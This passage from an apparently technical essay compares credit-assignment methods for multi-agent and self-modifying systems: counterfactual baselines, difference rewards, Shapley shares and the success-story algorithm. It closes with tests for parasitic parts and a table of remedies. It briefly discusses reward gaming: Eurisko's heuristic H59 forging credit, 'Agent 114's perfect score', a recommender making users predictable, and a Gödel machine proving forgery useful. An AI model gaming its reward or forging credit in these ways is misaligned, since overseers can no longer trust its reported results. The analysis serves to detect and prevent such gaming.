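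Removal has a subtler flaw, which Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026) describe in *The Trace Is the State*. Later agents may react to an empty message in ways they would never react to a real one. The measured effect then includes their reaction to the gap as well as the loss of the agent's work, and more runs do not reduce this error. Chen and colleagues instead replace a message with others that the same agent could have written, let the rest of the team finish, and compare the results. They subtract the average result of the alternatives, called the *counterfactual baseline*, from the reward. This resembles Wolpert and Tumer's use of an average choice instead of removal.

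With four runs for each alternative, the method's rankings had a correlation of 0.69 with rankings from the same procedure using 16 runs, close to the 0.73 correlation between two sets of 16-run rankings. A network trained to predict the results reached only 0.29. The method also trained a better team of two agents, which solved 82.8 percent of the same 500 problems, compared with 74.5 percent for a team trained on one shared score. On easier school problems, both teams solved 93.4 percent. Because the method reruns only the later part of a conversation, it generated 10 messages for each problem, compared with 16 for eight complete runs.

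Credit estimates were much less reliable in longer chains. Chen and colleagues divided the runs into two halves, ranked the alternatives for the first message in each half, and compared the rankings. The correlation was 0.64 in a team of two, 0.15 in a chain of five and 0.01 in a chain of ten. Noise roughly doubled between the shortest chain and the longest, but the correlation fell mainly because the choice of first message hardly affected a result nine steps later. The method also requires a complete record of what each agent reads, including tool results and stored memory. If an agent changes something that the system cannot restore, such as a live website, the guarantee on the estimates no longer holds.

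Comparing an agent's message with others it could have sent is useful for training but a poor way to find free riders. The agent gets about zero credit for each message whether its possible messages are all equally useless or all equally essential.

### Dividing the whole result

Difference rewards do not generally add up to the system's result. If rule B earns nothing alone, A's difference reward is 80 and B's is −20, which add up to 60 when the result is 80. The *Shapley value*, from the theory of cooperative games, divides the result exactly. As *Shapley-Coop* (2025) explains it, the value depends on how much an agent adds to every team it could join. Suppose the parts join one at a time. The Shapley value is what a part adds when it joins, averaged over every possible order:

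$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big]$$

Here *N* is the set of all *n* parts, and *v(S)* is the result that a group *S* achieves by itself.

| Order | A adds | B adds |
|---|---|---|
| A joins first | 100 | −20 |
| B joins first | 80 | 0 |
| Average | 90 | −10 |

The shares add up to 80, but they do not always meet Wolpert and Tumer's condition. Suppose B changes so that it earns 30 alone but cuts the joint result to 60. B now adds 30 if it joins first and −40 if it joins second, so its share rises from −10 to −5 even though the system loses another 20. Its difference reward would fall from −20 to −40.

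Shapley shares work better than difference rewards when parts change their behaviour together. Suppose either of two parts can do a job worth 100 alone. Removing one would not lower the result, so both difference rewards are 0. If the parts instead divide the job so that both are needed, and the result falls to 90, each difference reward rises to 90. The rewards now total 180, although the result is worse. Wolpert and Tumer's condition does not rule this out, because it covers only changes by one part at a time. Neither part would gain by starting the arrangement alone, but a developer who copied the pairs with the highest rewards would favour it. Shapley shares always add up to the actual result, so they would fall from 50 each to 45 each.

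Calculating exact Shapley values quickly becomes impractical. A team of ten has 1,024 possible groups and a team of twenty has more than a million, while removing one member at a time takes only 11 or 21 evaluations. *Who Deserves the Reward?* (2026) presents a training method based on the Shapley formula, but in practice the method removes each worker once. It masks the worker and keeps the other agents' interactions unchanged. If those interactions include replies to the masked worker, the proof for difference rewards no longer applies.

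Teams trained this way averaged 32.6 on four sets of research questions, compared with 30.8 for the best team trained without individual credit. The share of worker calls that harmed the answer fell from 5.5 to 4.4 percent, and the share that helped rose from 11.0 to 13.0 percent. About 83 percent of calls still made no difference. Some of these were probably backups, since two workers who find the same fact both get zero credit.

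Part of the planner's reward is the average of its workers' positive credits, so creating an idle worker lowers the reward. This discourages the planner from creating the useless sub-agents that Moonshot worried about when it trained Kimi's coordinator. But a worker earns credit only if the team fails without it, so the planner also has a reason to leave workers tasks it could have done itself.

### Undoing changes that do not pay

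Removing a part shows what the system currently loses without it. A program that modifies itself can also compare its reward before and after each change. Schmidhuber, Zhao and Wiering (1997) built this comparison into the *success-story algorithm*, described in *Shifting Inductive Bias with Success-Story Algorithm, Adaptive Levin Search, and Incremental Self-Improvement*.

Before changing itself, the program saves the old version of whatever it will change. At each check, it compares the reward per unit of time since its latest checkpoint with the reward per unit of time since the one before. If the rate since the latest checkpoint is not higher, it restores the old version, deletes that checkpoint and repeats the comparison with the next one down. Otherwise it keeps its changes and adds a new checkpoint. If *R(t)* is the total reward up to time *t*, the surviving checkpoints *t*₁ to *t<sub>k</sub>*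 satisfy

$$\frac{R(t)}{t} < \frac{R(t)-R(t_1)}{t-t_1} < \dots < \frac{R(t)-R(t_k)}{t-t_k}$$

Suppose a program earns 10 in its first 100 steps, 20 in the next 100 after one change, and 15 in the last 100 after another.

| Period | Reward | Steps | Reward per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since the start | 45 | 300 | 0.150 |
| Since the first change | 35 | 200 | 0.175 |
| Since the second change | 15 | 100 | 0.150 |

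The program undoes the second change because the rate since that change is lower than the rate since the first. It keeps the first change because 0.175 is higher than 0.150. Time spent on learning also counts, so a change that makes the program calculate for longer has to improve results enough to make up for the extra time.

An early change gets credit for later improvements that it made possible, but a useless change can also get credit for later improvements that it did nothing to cause. Suppose a program receives a reward of 0.1 per step, makes a useless change at step 190, and makes a useful one at step 200 that raises its reward to 0.3 per step. At step 300, the average reward per step is 0.17 since the start, 0.28 since the useless change and 0.30 since the useful one. Each average is higher than the one before, so both changes survive. A check at step 199 would have removed the useless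 change, but frequent checks would also remove good changes whose benefits take time to appear. Schmidhuber and colleagues let the program learn when to run the checks, so a change that postponed the next check would also postpone its own removal.

The algorithm cannot guarantee that reward will rise steadily or that it will improve at any particular speed. It also has only one observation of each change, which is the reward received since that change. Schmidhuber (2017) describes a 1997 experiment in which two self-modifying agents dealt with two doors and two keys. The first agent to reach the goal received a reward of 5, and the other received 3. The time per trial fell from 300,000 steps to 5,000, but this result does not show how much of the improvement came from undoing changes.

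The algorithm also measures success only by reward, regardless of how the reward is obtained. It would have counted Agent 114's perfect score as a success, as well as a recommender's change that made its users more predictable, because that change would raise the rate of reward.

In *Lifelong Credit Assignment with the Success-Story Algorithm* (2011), Schmidhuber called the algorithm "a very simple but general method waiting to be re-discovered". The Huxley-Gödel Machine, which rates an agent partly by its descendants, is fairly close to it. *Beneath the Surface* (2026) gives some support for judging agents by their later effects. Its experiments used four pools of four agents, with three modified copies of each agent. In all four pools, the copies that improved most came from an agent other than the top scorer. This is weak evidence, because the same result would occur about 32 percent of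 the time if scores and later improvement were unrelated. High scorers also have less room to improve.

Schmidhuber's Gödel machine requires proof that a change is beneficial, rather than a record of past reward. According to *Gödel Machines*, it starts with a formal description of its hardware, initial code and goal, and must prove that making a change is more useful than continuing to search for a better one. It therefore passes up any change whose benefit it cannot prove. A proof also doesn't establish that the designer described the right goal. If the goal gave points for names on a list of discoverers, the machine could correctly prove that forging names was useful.

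### Using the same ideas as tests

A designer can use these calculations to look for parasites without using them to set any part's reward. The simplest test is to remove a part, run the system again and see whether the results get worse. If Lenat had switched off H59 and Eurisko had kept making equally good discoveries, he would have known that H59's Worth of 999 did not reflect its own work.

Small effects take many runs to detect. If a part raises the system's success rate from 60 to 65 percent, a designer needs about 1,500 runs with the part and 1,500 without it to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 percent significance level. A part whose removal changes nothing may still be useful as a backup for another part. Removing parts in pairs would reveal this, though a system with 50 parts has 1,225 pairs. Some effects, such as the variety that a parasite added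 to Ray's soup, appear only after a long time.

Where reruns are impractical, a designer can take any group of parts and compare the value that members credit to each other with the reward that the group receives from outside. If three rules have a combined score of 2,700, of which 2,600 came from their ratings of each other and 100 from results that an outside test approved, they look like a ring. The comparison has to cover groups because a legitimate supplier, such as rule Z in Holland's system, gets all of its income from another rule. The outside reward appears only when Z and its customer A are counted together.

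These accounts would not expose H59, because its false entries linked it to real discoveries. Removing H59 would reveal the forgery, provided the test measured the discoveries themselves rather than the list of discoverers.

The table compares how well the remedies, including conserved currency and context swapping, deal with four problems. *Outer selection* here means selection between learners that favours habits their own training does not reward.

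| Remedy | False credit | Free-riding | Mutual reward | Incentives from outer selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protected layer | Works if it also protects the records | No effect | Works only if it holds every judge | No effect; it may protect the selection rule that creates them |
| Outside judge of finished results | Stops false claims only if the test is sound | No effect without a way to divide the result | Ratings inside the group bring in no outside reward | No effect |
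| Difference rewards | Work if the estimate does not rely on the part's own records | Work for changes by one part at a time | Praise earns nothing, but parts can become indispensable together | No effect |
| Shapley shares | Work under the same condition | Mostly work, but a harmful change can raise a part's share | Parts cannot increase the total paid without improving the result | No effect |
| Undoing changes | Fails if the false credit counts as reward | Useless changes can survive beside useful ones | Works only if reward comes from outside | Can create them |
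| Conserved currency | Also needs protected records | Needs clear ownership and competent buyers | Rings without customers go broke if they pay running costs | No effect |
| Context swapping | No effect | No effect | No effect | Weakens them where environments are interchangeable |
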